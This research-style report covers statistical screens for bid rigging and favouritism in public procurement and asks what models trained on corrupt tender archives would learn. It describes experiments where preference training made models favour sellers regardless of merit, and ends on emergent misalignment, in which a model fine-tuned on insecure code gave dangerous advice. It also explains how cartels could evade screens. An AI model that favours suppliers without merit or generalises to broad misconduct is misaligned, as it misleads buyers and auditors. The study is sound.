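Kawai and Nakabayashi used tenders in which the firms bid again if every first-round bid is above the buyer's secret maximum price. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, describe the sign of collusion as "the persistence of designated winners across rebidding rounds". Suppose A bids 1.000 and B bids 1.001, and both are too high. The two firms apparently wanted the job about equally, so B should bid lower than A in the second round about as often as A bids lower than B. If A is still lower in 95 of 100 such cases, competition is a poor explanation.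 If the firms in second and third place often trade places while the leader hardly ever loses its lead, then the bids do change between rounds, and something is protecting the leader.

A third test, by Kawai and co-authors, compares near-tied bidders to help distinguish collusion from honest competition. The Ticino cartel favoured firms with free capacity, so its winners would have had a smaller backlog of unfinished contracts than its losers. But this also happens under honest competition, because a firm with idle crews can bid less. Similarly, an incumbent, the firm that held the previous contract, may keep winning because it knows the job.

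Under competition, though, the bids should already reflect these advantages. If two firms' bids differ by a fraction of a percent, which one is lower is nearly random, so narrow winners should resemble narrow losers in backlog and incumbency. In 400 near-ties between an incumbent and another firm, chance alone would give the incumbent about 200 wins, with a standard deviation of 10. If it won 280, lower costs could not explain the excess, because they would have produced a clearly lower bid.

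An agreement to protect incumbents would explain why they win near-ties unusually often, but so would an official who tells the incumbent what the others have bid. The result would show that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. The test also needs many near-ties, and a cartel that always leaves a gap of 3% will produce few. It seems better suited to cartels like the one in Ohio, where firms left each other's existing customers alone and the spread of bids did not reveal collusion.

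These tests rest on firmer reasoning than a trained classifier, but they are usually less useful for deciding which tenders or firms to investigate. Imhof and colleagues object that a test for a whole market rarely provides enough evidence to open a formal investigation, because an authority needs grounds to suspect particular firms before it can search their offices. A classifier can flag individual tenders and the firms that bid in them, but it produces more false alarms.

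### How authorities use screens, and how cartels can evade them

Screening has led to at least one major case. COMCO opened its investigation in See-Gaster in 2013 mainly because of a statistical analysis of tenders from 2004 to 2010, which had pointed to six firms. It later added two more, one that had never bid in the canton's tenders and another that had bid too rarely to stand out. COMCO found that the cartel had tried to rig at least 200 contracts, and in 2016 it imposed fines of more than 5 million francs in total. But the screen exposed the cartel only after its members had stopped colluding, which they did in June 2009 after COMCO searched firms in another canton.

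Buyers can also screen their own tenders. In *Detecting Bid Rigging*, the consultancy Swiss Economics describes a tool it built for a Swiss canton, based on the CV and the relative distance. In *On suspicious tracks*, Wallimann and Sticher (2023) screened 1,818 tenders of the Swiss Federal Railways and flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of them, depending on the method and the threshold. Nobody knows whether there was a cartel. The models had misclassified about a fifth of the tenders in the confirmed cases, so a market without collusion could have produced that many flags.

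Many public records give only the bidders' names and the winner. According to Villamil and Kertész, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has documented screens in Brazil, Korea and Denmark that compare how often firms win, or how they do against particular competitors. In their own study, from November 2026, they look for pairs of firms in which one keeps losing to the other. Suppose firms A and B both bid in ten tenders, each with four bidders. If every bidder had an equal chance, B would win two or three on average, and the probability of it winning nine or more would be about 3 in 100,000.

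Villamil and Kertész applied this idea to 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines from 2017 to 2025, correcting for the large number of pairs. They found 8,728 such relationships, spread over 407 of 564 local markets. They also ranked the district offices by how many of their contested tenders involved one of these relationships. Officials had referred three offices to the competition authority for bid rigging, and two of them ranked in the top twelve for 2023–2025. This result is encouraging, but it rests on only three offices. The calculation also assumes that all bidders are equally likely to win, so a firm that is cheaper than its rivals will appear to have many recurrent losers. Villamil and Kertész say the method can't establish collusion on its own.

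A cartel that knows about the screens can try to avoid them, most simply by multiplying every bid by the same number. If four firms would honestly bid 1.00, 1.06, 1.15 and 1.22, and they all add 30%, the bids become 1.30, 1.378, 1.495 and 1.586. The CV stays at 8.8% and the RD at 0.75. Imhof proves that none of the single-tender screens in his paper would detect this.

He thinks the trick has limits in practice, because buyers have some idea of what a job should cost and would notice the highest bids. The cartel also can't use it to give the contract to another member whose turn it is, because the firm with the lowest honest bid still wins. Members could also spread their cover bids more widely, or some could choose not to bid. Any of these methods would weaken the usual signals, though some would leave other traces, such as falling numbers of bidders. A clean result from the CV and the RD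 is therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially once firms know that the buyer computes them.

### What a model would learn from such records

Nobody appears to have trained a model on the files of the Ticino firms or their customers, so what follows is an inference from how the cartel worked.

The buyers could check bids against engineers' estimates, but the engineers had gradually absorbed the cartel's prices into those estimates. This is why honest bids came in 25–30% below them in 2005. Suppose a job would cost 1.00 million under competition, but the cartel charges 1.35 million. After a few years, the buyer's archive contains estimates of about 1.35 million, bids slightly above that and an award at 1.35 million, all consistent with one another. A model trained on this archive would treat 1.35 million as the normal price. If an outsider offered to do the work for 1.00 million, the bid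 would be 26% below that price, and software that flags unrealistically low bids might well recommend rejecting the only honest one.

A model trained on a cartel member's archive would learn something different, and what it learned would depend on which files survived. Wallimann and colleagues count 974 bids in 149 rigged Ticino tenders. If each tender had one intended winner, 825 of those bids, or about five in six, were cover bids, which are designed to lose. A model trained to imitate a typical member's bids would therefore mostly imitate cover bids. If the archive also contained the calculations the firms made before their meetings, the model could learn to raise its bid after hearing from a rival, as described earlier.

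If those early calculations were missing, the problem would be harder to see. Members had to be able to justify their cover bids line by line, so the inflated total would come with inflated prices for gravel, labour and machine hours. A model that learned to estimate costs from these documents would overestimate them and could keep bidding at the cartel's level without contacting a rival. If several bidders used such models and the mark-up was similar for each, their bids would amount to honest bids multiplied by a common factor, which the CV and the RD can't detect.

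## Officials who favour suppliers: scored tenders in China, campaign donors in Colombia

The Ticino firms rigged tenders without the buyer's help. An official who wants a particular supplier to win can do it more simply, by writing the rules so that only that supplier can score well. This works even if the tender is open to every firm and independent experts mark the offers.

Many governments buy through scored tenders, in which each offer earns points for price and quality and the highest total wins. Chen (2024), a World Bank economist, studied how Chinese officials abuse them in *Rigging the Scores*. The buyer publishes the scoring rule, firms have a month to prepare their offers, and a panel of at least five randomly chosen experts marks them. A formula sets the points for price:

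price points = price weight × (lowest price offered ÷ firm's own price)

The law limits the price weight to 30–60 points out of 100 for goods and 10–30 for construction and services. Many buyers choose the lowest weight allowed, which leaves 70 points for quality in tenders for goods and 90 in tenders for services.

Random selection makes the experts harder to bribe. But they can only apply the rule they are given, and the official can fill it with requirements that the favoured firm meets and its rivals don't.

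### A fertiliser tender

In 2013 a county agriculture department in China bought organic fertiliser on a budget of about 5 million yuan. Three firms took part in the tender. Chen (2025) lists some of the odd requirements in a talk on her study. The supplier needed registered capital of more than 5 million yuan, which was unusual for a fertiliser firm, and the product had to contain particular bacteria. The scoring rule also included a promise to respond to requests within 30 minutes, so the firm had to be nearby.

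| Firm | Quality (out of 70) | Price (out of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.4 | 29.9 | 98.3 |
| B | 21.2 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| C | 17.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 |

A's price was about 0.3% higher than B's. A's quality points alone exceeded B's total score, so B would have lost even if it had offered the fertiliser for almost nothing.

Firm A had promised the department's deputy director a kickback of 5%. Chinese rules require at least three qualified bidders in an open tender, but honest firms could see from the requirements that they had no chance, so A invited B and C to take part and prepared their documents. Investigators found the case only about five years after the tender, during another corruption inquiry. A court sentenced the deputy director to seven years in prison.

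B's and C's offers were cover bids. The bidders colluded, as in Ticino, but here they did so as part of an arrangement with the buyer. The record was still accurate, because B and C did lack what the rule required. *An Empirical Study of Scoring Auctions and Quality Manipulation Corruption* (2021) examines a different fraud, in which an evaluator exaggerates a favoured firm's quality score in exchange for a bribe, so the record would be inaccurate.

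### Chen's test for tailored rules

Chen collected records of more than 300,000 procurement projects in one province from 2006 to January 2021. Her *Reproducibility package for Rigging The Scores* (2025) identifies the province as Guangdong. About 61% of the tenders had exactly three bidders, the legal minimum, and narrow wins were rare in those tenders.

Large winning margins are suspicious for the same reason as the isolated winning bids in Japan, since the winner could have charged more, or spent less on quality, and still won. To make this precise, Chen estimates each firm's "pseudotype", k, which is the highest score it could reach without making a loss:

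k = s + G(s) ÷ [(n − 1) × g(s)]

Here s is the firm's actual score and n is the number of bidders. G(s) is the share of scores in similar tenders that are no higher than s, and g(s) is how densely the scores cluster around s. The added term is the firm's profit, measured in points.

Suppose three firms bid, and scores in similar tenders are spread evenly between 50 and 80. For a firm that scores 70, G(s) ÷ g(s) is 20, and dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives 10. So its k is 80, meaning it could have scored 10 points more before losing money. If it wins, each rival's k lies between 50 and 80, and the higher of the two averages 70, which equals the winner's score. Under competition, a winner should therefore score about as much as its strongest rival could have scored without losing money.

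For a single tender, the test compares the losers' average k with the value expected under competition, given the winning score. In the fertiliser tender, the expected value was 90.7 and the actual average was 53.9. A gap that large would arise by chance in about two of every 1,000 honest tenders.

Rigged tenders also distort the estimate of what normal competition looks like. Chen therefore removes the tenders that fail the test, re-estimates from the rest, and repeats. In simulations, this classified about 90% of tenders correctly. But she created the simulated rigged tenders mainly by lowering the losers' scores by 10 to 20 points, which is the pattern the test looks for. The simulations are good evidence that the test can find such gaps between winners' and losers' scores, but not that corruption causes them.

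### What the 65% and the 91% measure

About 65% of the tenders failed the test, and Chen calls this the corruption rate. The figure uses a 10% significance level, at which one honest tender in ten would fail by chance. Correcting for the large number of tests lowers it to 57%, and also tightening the significance level to 5% lowers it to 45%. A second method, which estimates the share of rigged tenders without classifying each one, gives 61%.

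All of these figures depend on Chen's model of competition. A cartel could produce the same gaps without any official's help, though Chen thinks this is unlikely because 86% of pairs of firms that met in a tender did so no more than twice. A winner that was far better than its rivals could also produce them. The basic model assumes that firms are alike before they learn their own costs, but Chen reports that allowing for some differences hardly changed the results.

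Her data on corruption investigations give some support to her reading. In the third quarter after an official came under investigation, tenders from that official's department were about 6 percentage points less likely to fail the test. An investigation shouldn't change whether a firm is really better than its rivals. But the effect didn't last, and it came from investigations of senior officials.

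Chen also asked five procurement experts to read the published requirements for 500 randomly chosen tenders. The experts didn't know who had bid or won, and none had previously evaluated the tenders assigned to them. In this survey, Chen counted a tender as corrupt if an expert highlighted any scoring rule as unnecessary or tailored.

| | Expert highlighted a rule | Expert highlighted none | Total |
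|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 317 | 32 | 349 |
| Passed the test | 58 | 93 | 151 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

The 91% in the study's abstract is the share of tenders failing the test (317 of 349) in which an expert also found a suspicious rule. It isn't the probability that those tenders were corrupt. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because experts found a suspicious rule in 75% of all the tenders, so a test that picked tenders at random would have scored about 75%. A more informative comparison is with the tenders that passed, where experts highlighted a rule in 38%. That gap is large, so the test and the experts are clearly detecting some of the same thing.

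One needless requirement was enough for a tender to count as corrupt, and an official might include one out of caution or copy it from an old file. But some of the experts' comments were very specific. A tender for closed-circuit television asked for only two of three certificates that buyers normally request together, and the expert suspected that the intended winner had only those two. According to Chen's talk, the expert named the supplier from the rules alone and was right. (Someone who knows the local industry that well might also have heard who won.)

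In a World Bank review also titled *Rigging the Scores*, Visintini (2025) reran Chen's code and reproduced the main results, but did not check the data against the original public records.

### Campaign donors in Colombia

Colombian mayors can award most municipal contracts without an open tender, so they often don't need to manipulate a scoring rule. *Pay-to-play* (Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño, 2025) linked about 6.8 million public contracts to donors in mayoral elections. Donors may legally receive contracts unless they gave more than 2% of the candidate's spending limit or another ban applies.

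Donor firms tended to be financially weaker than other firms, and individual donors were more likely to have a relative in the public sector, so simply comparing donors with non-donors would be misleading. Gulzar and colleagues instead compared the change in each donor's contracts after the election with the change for non-donors in the same municipality. The two groups had followed similar trends before the election. Afterwards, donors' chance of getting a contract in a given half-year rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to non-donors, or 28% of the non-donors' earlier average, and the value of their contracts rose by 17%. The gains appeared only in contracts that mayors could award at their discretion. Donors' contracts also had more frequent and larger cost overruns.

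This method removes fixed differences between donors and non-donors, but people may donate just when they decide to pursue public work, and so might have won more contracts anyway. Donors to the runner-up gained about as much as donors to the winner, which fits this explanation, although runners-up usually get a council seat and may be able to return favours too. The advantage also outlasted the mayor. People who donated in 2015 received contracts worth 16.4% more than non-donors' during the next mayoral term and 13.9% more during the one after it. Gulzar and colleagues interpret this as donors buying long-term access.

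A randomised trial gives better evidence that mayors' discretion played a part. After the 2023 elections, the researchers randomly assigned the mayors of 659 of the 876 municipalities with at least one reported donor to receive a letter about the rules on contracts for donors. Some letters were marked as copied to investigative journalists, some to the Inspector General, who can discipline officials, and the rest named no other recipient. Half the letters in each group also listed local donors and their recent contracts.

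Only the letter that included the list and was copied to the Inspector General had a statistically significant effect. It lowered a donor's chance of getting a contract in a given month by 0.7 percentage points, about 30% of the usual rate, and the value of donors' contracts by 4.3%. Donors from earlier elections, who weren't on the lists, saw no drop. The drop among listed donors suggests that they hadn't been winning purely on merit, though a mayor might also turn down a deserving donor to avoid trouble.

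It is less clear which part of the letter mattered. Adding the list made a significant difference when the Inspector General was copied in (p = 0.025). The study's text also reports a significant difference between letters with the list copied to the Inspector General and those copied to the journalists, but its table gives p = 0.16. Even if none of the six kinds of letter worked, six independent tests at the 5% level would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result.

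### Red flags and their innocent causes

Chen needed every bidder's score, and Gulzar and colleagues needed a register of donors. Many buyers have neither, so investigators often rely on red flags, which are features of a single tender that are associated with corruption. Common examples are a single bidder, a very short deadline, or requirements that seem to describe one firm's product. The Open Contracting Partnership (2024), a non-profit that promotes open procurement data, defines red flags in its guide as indicators of "potential risks".

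Mihály Fazekas and his colleagues did much of the work of turning these warning signs into statistics. In *Anatomy of grand corruption*, Fazekas, Toth and King (2013) drew possible warning signs from qualitative evidence about how procurement corruption works, then used Hungarian data to test which were linked to restricted access to contracts. A short deadline, for example, would be a useful sign if it tended to leave only one bidder. They combined the signs into a single index of corruption risk.

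*Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (Fazekas and Kocsis, 2016) extended the approach to 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries. Its two measures were the share of tenders with a single bidder in competitive markets and a combined score of red flags. Both correlated with surveys of perceived corruption and with more specific signs, such as prices and whether suppliers were registered in tax havens. This is reasonable evidence that the measures can compare countries, but much weaker evidence about any one tender, because a country's average can be informative even if most of its flagged tenders are honest.

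Each of these flags can have an innocent cause. A remote town may attract one bidder because only one firm works nearby. A flood can force a buyer to set a short deadline, and a hospital may need parts that fit the scanner it already owns. Linking the flags to restricted competition doesn't rule out innocent causes, because all three buyers would have little competition for their contracts even without corruption.

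A stricter check is to compare the flags with evidence about the firms themselves. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (2022) did this for Italian roadworks, using data on each firm's corruption risk. Tenders scored on several criteria, instead of price alone, were associated with higher risk. But the most obvious flags, which officials know auditors check, were either unrelated to risk or associated with lower risk. One of these was invoking "urgency" to use a special procedure. The fertiliser tender shows why obvious flags fail, because A avoided the best-known one, a single bidder, by bringing in two sham bidders.

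### What a model could learn from these records

No published study appears to have trained a model on the Chinese or Colombian files, but how each scheme worked suggests what a model would learn from them.

A model trained to predict awards from the scores in past Chinese tenders would learn to choose the offer with the highest total, as the law requires. In the fertiliser tender, A had the highest total and won. Exchanging the firms' names would not change the model's choices. A model trained to mark the offers could also give B a low mark for quality while following the published rule. Neither model would detect anything wrong, because the official had fixed the result before there were any offers to score.

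A model trained to draft tender documents, however, would learn to reproduce the tailoring, because its input might be a short request for fertiliser and its recorded output the full set of requirements. Experts highlighted a rule in 375 of the 500 Chinese files, so the earlier objection that corrupt examples may be too rare to matter is weak here.

Such a model might not keep favouring the same firm, because the clause about bacteria would be useless in a tender for office chairs. But it could put a high capital threshold, a 30-minute response time or a long list of certificates in almost any tender, and these would favour large or local firms whether or not anyone had paid a bribe. An honest official who asked for a standard document could get one that shut out most of the market. An audit therefore has to examine the documents a model drafts as well as the firms it chooses.

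Colombia's contract records list the favoured suppliers but don't show why they were favoured, because campaign donations are recorded in a separate electoral database. Donors received about 99,000 of the 6.8 million contracts, or 1.5%, so a model trained on the whole national record might learn little about them. A model trained on one mayor's discretionary awards could learn to suggest the same few contractors, and someone reading that mayor's files could not tell that they were donors.

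### The missing outcomes of rejected bidders

A buyer cannot tell from the chosen suppliers' performance alone whether officials were right to favour them. Suppose firm A won 100 contracts and delivered on time in 90 of them. The preference for A did harm if the rejected firms would have delivered on time in 95, but the officials chose well if those firms would have managed only 70. The archive would be identical in both cases, because it records only the deliveries that took place.

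A model trained to predict on-time delivery would have the same problem. It would have 100 examples from A and none from the rejected firms, so it could only estimate their performance from other features of their offers. If the buyer followed its predictions and kept choosing A, each new contract would add only to A's record.

Tailored rules make the gap worse. B and C never made serious offers, and the firms that saw the requirements and stayed away aren't in the file. Gulzar and colleagues faced a related problem, because contract records include the non-donors who won work but not those who won none. They used census data to estimate the number of non-donors without contracts, assuming one potential contractor per household. This made their comparison of who got contracts fairer, but the census can't show how well the people without contracts would have done the work.

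Chen estimated the effect of favouritism by simulating tenders without the rules that experts had highlighted and calculating how the favoured winners would have bid if they had needed to compete. Their prices fell by 12% and quality rose by 4%. With two more bidders, prices fell by 14.5%. These results depend on her estimates of the firms' costs, which she had to infer from tenders that passed her test because a sham bid reveals little about what a firm could really offer.

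Researchers can also look for outcomes outside the procurement files. In *Kamikazes in Public Procurements*, Fazio and Žaldokas studied roads whose contracts had attracted sham bidders. These roads needed repairs nearly a year earlier than comparable ones, and accidents due to poor maintenance rose by 13.7%. The comparison depends on how well the roads are matched, and even a good match can't show how a losing firm would have built the same road.

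A buyer could collect some of the missing evidence by splitting a few orders between the two best offers and recording how both suppliers perform. In the fertiliser tender, though, firm A had written the second-best offer, which firm B submitted.

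## An experiment in which models learned to prefer a supplier

An experimenter can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by deciding in advance which offer is better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Source Preference in the Wild*, the closest published test of learned favouritism. They trained three models on choices between products, controlled how often each seller had the better one, and then checked which seller the models chose when the products were equally good.

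### How preference training works

The experiment used preference training, in which each example contains a request, a better answer and a worse one. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The fine-tuning described earlier needs only the recorded answer. Tender files usually contain both a preferred and a rejected answer, since they record who lost as well as who won.

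Song and colleagues used a common version called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Foster and Rawski, who used the same method in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, a study of AI managers, give the penalty for one example:

penalty = −log σ(c × [log(P(better) ÷ P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse))])

P is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training began. The constant c was 0.1 in both studies. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

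At the start of training, P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the penalty is about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and the penalty falls to about 0.626. As with the earlier formula, the penalty doesn't depend on why one answer was considered better.

### Invented sellers with real products

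Song and colleagues collected real search results for shopping requests and removed the sellers' names and web addresses. They paired the products so that one met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements, such as a material or a price limit, than the other. They then attached invented seller names, such as Kelto and Varnis. The right answer was always the product that met more requirements, whoever sold it.

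They made three versions of the training data, each with the same 5,000 pairs of products and the same right answers. Kelto had the better product in 80% of the pairs in one version, 50% in another and 20% in the third. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the models couldn't learn to favour the first or second position.

The test used new requests and pairs of products that met the same requirements. Each pair appeared four times, with both product orders and both ways of assigning the seller names. A model that chose based only on the product descriptions, or only on their order, would therefore pick each seller half the time.

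Song and colleagues ran the experiment with three pairs of invented names, then repeated it with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table gives the range of results across the three models.

| Training data | Invented seller chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 50% | 54–63% |
| Seller had the better product in 50% of pairs | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| In 80% of pairs | 70–75% | 78–83% |
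| In 20% of pairs | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The test counted only the likelier answer to each prompt, so a model that went by the name alone would have chosen the favoured seller every time. The 70–75% rates therefore don't show that the models were roughly matching the 80% in their training data. A rate of 74% would result if the name decided 48% of the comparisons and something else, such as the description, decided the rest, with half of those going to each seller.

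A model that always judged the requirements correctly would have got every training example right without knowing which supplier sold each product. But judging requirements is hard, and the supplier's name was an easy clue that usually indicated the right answer. The models learned to use the name and kept using it when it no longer gave any information about the product.

The experiment is good evidence that preference training can make a model favour a seller it has never heard of. All three models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger models may rely less on such a clue because they judge requirements better.

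### Preferences in existing models

Song and colleagues also looked for preferences in 12 existing models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers by searching the live web and choosing from up to ten results.

Here the researchers couldn't control which website had the better items, so they compared only items from different websites that met the same requirements. A separate model judged which requirements each item met, without seeing the website's name, and agreed with human judges about as often as those judges agreed with one another. The researchers also showed each list repeatedly, rotating it until every item had appeared in every position, and compared items at the same position.

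A simple win rate would still depend on the competition, because a website that mostly appeared alongside unpopular ones would look popular. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from the results of paired comparisons and takes into account whom each one faced. Every website has a rating β, which one can convert into a strength, e^β. If websites A and B have strengths a and b, then

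P(only A's item chosen) = a ÷ (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(only B's item chosen) = b ÷ (a + b + ν√(ab))

The remaining probability is that of a tie, in which the model selects both items or neither, and a larger ν makes ties more common. If ν is zero, the first formula reduces to σ(β_A − β_B), the same function as in the DPO penalty. The researchers found the ratings that best fitted all the comparisons, then scored each website against an average one, which has a strength of 1:

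preference score = (a − 1) ÷ (a + 1 + ν√a)

For example, if a is 4 and ν is 2.5, the model selects only A's item 40% of the time, only the average website's item 10% of the time, and both or neither the other 50%. A's score is 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others, and they mostly agreed on which. Every model preferred Walmart, for example, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

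To find out whether these preferences could outweigh quality, the researchers compared items where one met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which a model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the worse item won 68% of the time. In the reverse case it won 2% of the time, and between two neutral websites 19%. (These are medians across models and types of request.)

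The 68% probably overstates how unreasonable the models were. Among the twenty most common websites in the shopping results, the six that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. Someone buying a rug may be better off with a Walmart page than a Facebook post that mentions one more of the right features. The ratings also came from the same searches as the 68%, so anything attractive about a website's pages that the list of requirements missed would have raised both.

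Another test kept the descriptions fixed and swapped the web addresses. The same description won more often under a preferred address than under an avoided one in all 36 combinations of model and request type. For shopping, the gap ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points. A gap of 65 means that the preferred address won about 82% of the time and the avoided one 18%. The gaps were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points). Three of the hotel results could have been due to chance.

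So the address itself matters, but it also carries information about where the link leads, some of which may be relevant to a shopper. The experiment with invented sellers doesn't have this problem, because the models' only information about Kelto came from the training data.

### Rebalancing and instructions

The Amazon results suggest that balanced training data can correct a model's preference for a supplier. All three models slightly favoured Amazon at first, and training them on data in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time almost eliminated the preference. Training them on data that favoured Amazon's rivals left them strongly biased against Amazon. A developer who uses this method therefore has to check that the correction hasn't gone too far and created a new preference.

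Instructions were less reliable. In a test with five existing models, the preferred seller's product won 69–96% of the time. When the researchers told the models that the seller's web address had nothing to do with the price, the rate changed by little more than one percentage point in either direction. Telling them that the less popular seller was usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points. But the second instruction only adds an opposite prejudice, which may be false, and whoever writes it has to know in advance which seller the model is biased against.

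*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers gave 12 models the same content under different source names, and their attempts to make the models disregard the source mostly failed.

Adding missing information helped more consistently. One agent chose a Walmart shirt partly because Walmart's "typical" prices made the shirt more likely to cost under $50, although neither listing gave a price. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models chose the preferred seller less often, with drops of 3 to 28 points. A buyer could apply this to tenders by requiring every bidder to fill in the same fields, so a model would have less to guess from a firm's reputation.

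### When the awards themselves are wrong

In the training experiment, Kelto had the better product in 80% of the pairs. The record was accurate, but the models relied on it too much. A corrupt archive differs because some of its contracts went to the worse offer.

This difference probably makes favouritism easier to learn. Suppose firms A and B compete for 1,000 contracts, and each makes the better offer 500 times. An officer gives A all 500 contracts it deserves and 300 that it doesn't. A wins 800 times, so its name goes with the recorded answer in 80% of pairs, as Kelto's did. But the table shows that merit is a worse guide to the recorded answer here than the name is.

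| Rule for predicting the recorded answer | Correct in Song and colleagues' data | Correct in the corrupt archive |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better offer | 100% | 70% |
| Choose the favoured seller | 80% | 80% |

In the experiment, the supplier's name was useful only to a model that sometimes misjudged the products. In the corrupt archive, the name would help even a model that judged every offer perfectly to predict the awards. A won 300 of the 500 times that B made the better offer, so software that always picks the likelier winner would still choose A in those cases. Song and colleagues tested their trained models only on equally good products, so it isn't known how often those models would have passed over a better one.

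If the officer hides the favouritism with inflated marks or tailored rules, every award will look correct on file. A model trained on those files would learn from much the same kind of data as the models in the experiment, where one seller usually met the stated requirements best. The experiment is therefore most directly relevant to well-hidden favouritism.

Rebalancing would be less effective on a corrupt archive. A developer could include each of the 1,000 pairs twice, the second time with the firms' names swapped and the same offer winning. The name would then no longer predict the winner, but 30% of the examples would still train the model to choose the worse offer. The model could also recognise A's offers by other clues.

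The effect may also be weaker in practice. Few firms win 80% of the contracts they bid for, and Song and colleagues tested no rates between 50% and 80%. The products in their experiment each had a short description and one rival, whereas a tender file can have hundreds of pages and several bidders, which gives a model many other things to learn from.

One could test this by deliberately corrupting fair awards. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which studies gender bias in hiring, uses a design that could be adapted. It injected controlled amounts of bias into hiring preferences, trained scoring models on them, and used the models' scores to select examples for fine-tuning a language model. A procurement version would switch the winner in a known share of tenders and measure how much favouritism each share produced.

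No published study appears to have shown that training on a real firm's records makes a model favour a supplier. *Whose Alignment?* uses real institutions and compares models' decision policies with those of the European Court of Human Rights and with consumer credit decisions. Spelling out the institution's past policy brought poorly matched models closer to the court, but had inconsistent effects for credit. This result is about how well models follow a policy, so it doesn't show what they would learn from a purchasing department's files.

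### An AI manager trained to follow chosen priorities

Foster and Rawski's study is closer to a corrupt archive in one respect, because the right answers in the training data followed whatever priorities the researchers chose. They put a small version of Llama 3.1 in charge of an imaginary firm. In each scenario, the model picked one of two to five options for wages, prices or spending on social benefits, each with stated gains or losses for shareholders, employees, customers and society.

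For each set of priorities, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model with DPO on 10,000 scenarios. The better answer was an argument for the option that best served those priorities, and the worse answer was an argument for a random alternative. They then gave each copy 1,000 new scenarios and estimated the weights that best explained its choices.

| Group | Weight before training | For-profit target | For-profit result | Non-profit target | Non-profit result |
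|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Employees | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Customers | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Society | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The models moved a long way towards their targets but didn't reach them. The for-profit version still gave employees about a quarter of the weight, although its training data gave them none. Training had a stronger effect than instructions here too, since telling the original model that it worked for a profit-seeking firm raised the shareholders' weight to only 0.57.

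This suggests that a model can learn a general priority from examples and apply it to new decisions, rather than only learning to prefer a particular name. A model trained on a corrupt buyer's files might likewise learn to favour local or large firms. But Foster and Rawski's training answers openly argued for the intended priority. An officer who favours a friend's company will write that it offered better quality, so a model would have to infer the real priority from the awards alone.

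The training also had side effects. In an invented dilemma, the for-profit version sacrificed two employees to save $10,000 of shareholder profit in all 20 runs, while the original model never did. The researchers had set the randomness of the answers almost to zero, so the 20 runs amount to little more than one observation. Personality questionnaires gave confusing results. The non-profit version scored lower than the original on narcissism, but on another questionnaire, according to Foster and Rawski's slides, it agreed much more strongly that it wanted to live in an expensive neighbourhood. Questionnaires designed for people probably do not measure anything stable in a model.

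### Preferences that the data barely mentions

A model can also acquire a preference for a company that hardly appears in its preference data. Most models say Nike when asked to name a brand of running shoe, but they choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) investigated this by testing 102 models on 42 kinds of product and service. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 kinds.

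To find out where the change came from, Parikh used three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. When choosing between the two brands, the models became 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to pick the one that models tend to favor after preference training. Yet in the 260,000 preference pairs used to train two of these models, Parikh found only four answers that recommended such a brand in the relevant categories, three marked as the better answer in their pair and one as the worse.

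Parikh suspects that the preference came from the models that judged which training answers were better. GPT-4o had rated the answers for one of the three trained models, and preference training moved that model 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, and a similar test on the other two models found no clear shift.

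Before any preference training, the models already leaned towards the specialist brands when a sentence was worded as advice, so the training may have strengthened an existing association. The timing is also uncertain for one model, whose actual answers changed only at a later stage. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which demographic effects were weak in pre-trained models and grew with later training.

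Merely reading about a product can also make a model choose it more often. *BiasBusters* (2025) continued training a model on text full of descriptions of one company's software tool for identifying languages. The model then chose that tool over others that did the same job 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. By analogy, a supplier whose brochures and emails fill a buyer's archive might gain an advantage with a model trained on it, even if the buyer awarded contracts fairly, though 12.8% is far from a dominant share.

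These results make it harder to trace a preference to its source. If a purchasing model favours firm A, the cause could be corrupt awards, A's prominence in the archive or something the model learned before training on it. In Ivey Business School's *Values and influences* (2026), Foster advises keeping a copy of the base model for comparison. If the base model favours A just as strongly, the preference probably didn't come from the archive.

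## Whether bad examples change a model's wider conduct

A model trained on corrupt records might learn a narrow fault, such as a preference for one supplier, but it might also become dishonest in general. It could then mislead an auditor or suggest fraud to someone who asked about something else. The evidence for such spread comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and later described in Nature.

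Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each recorded answer contained code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated matters, such as how to make money quickly, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

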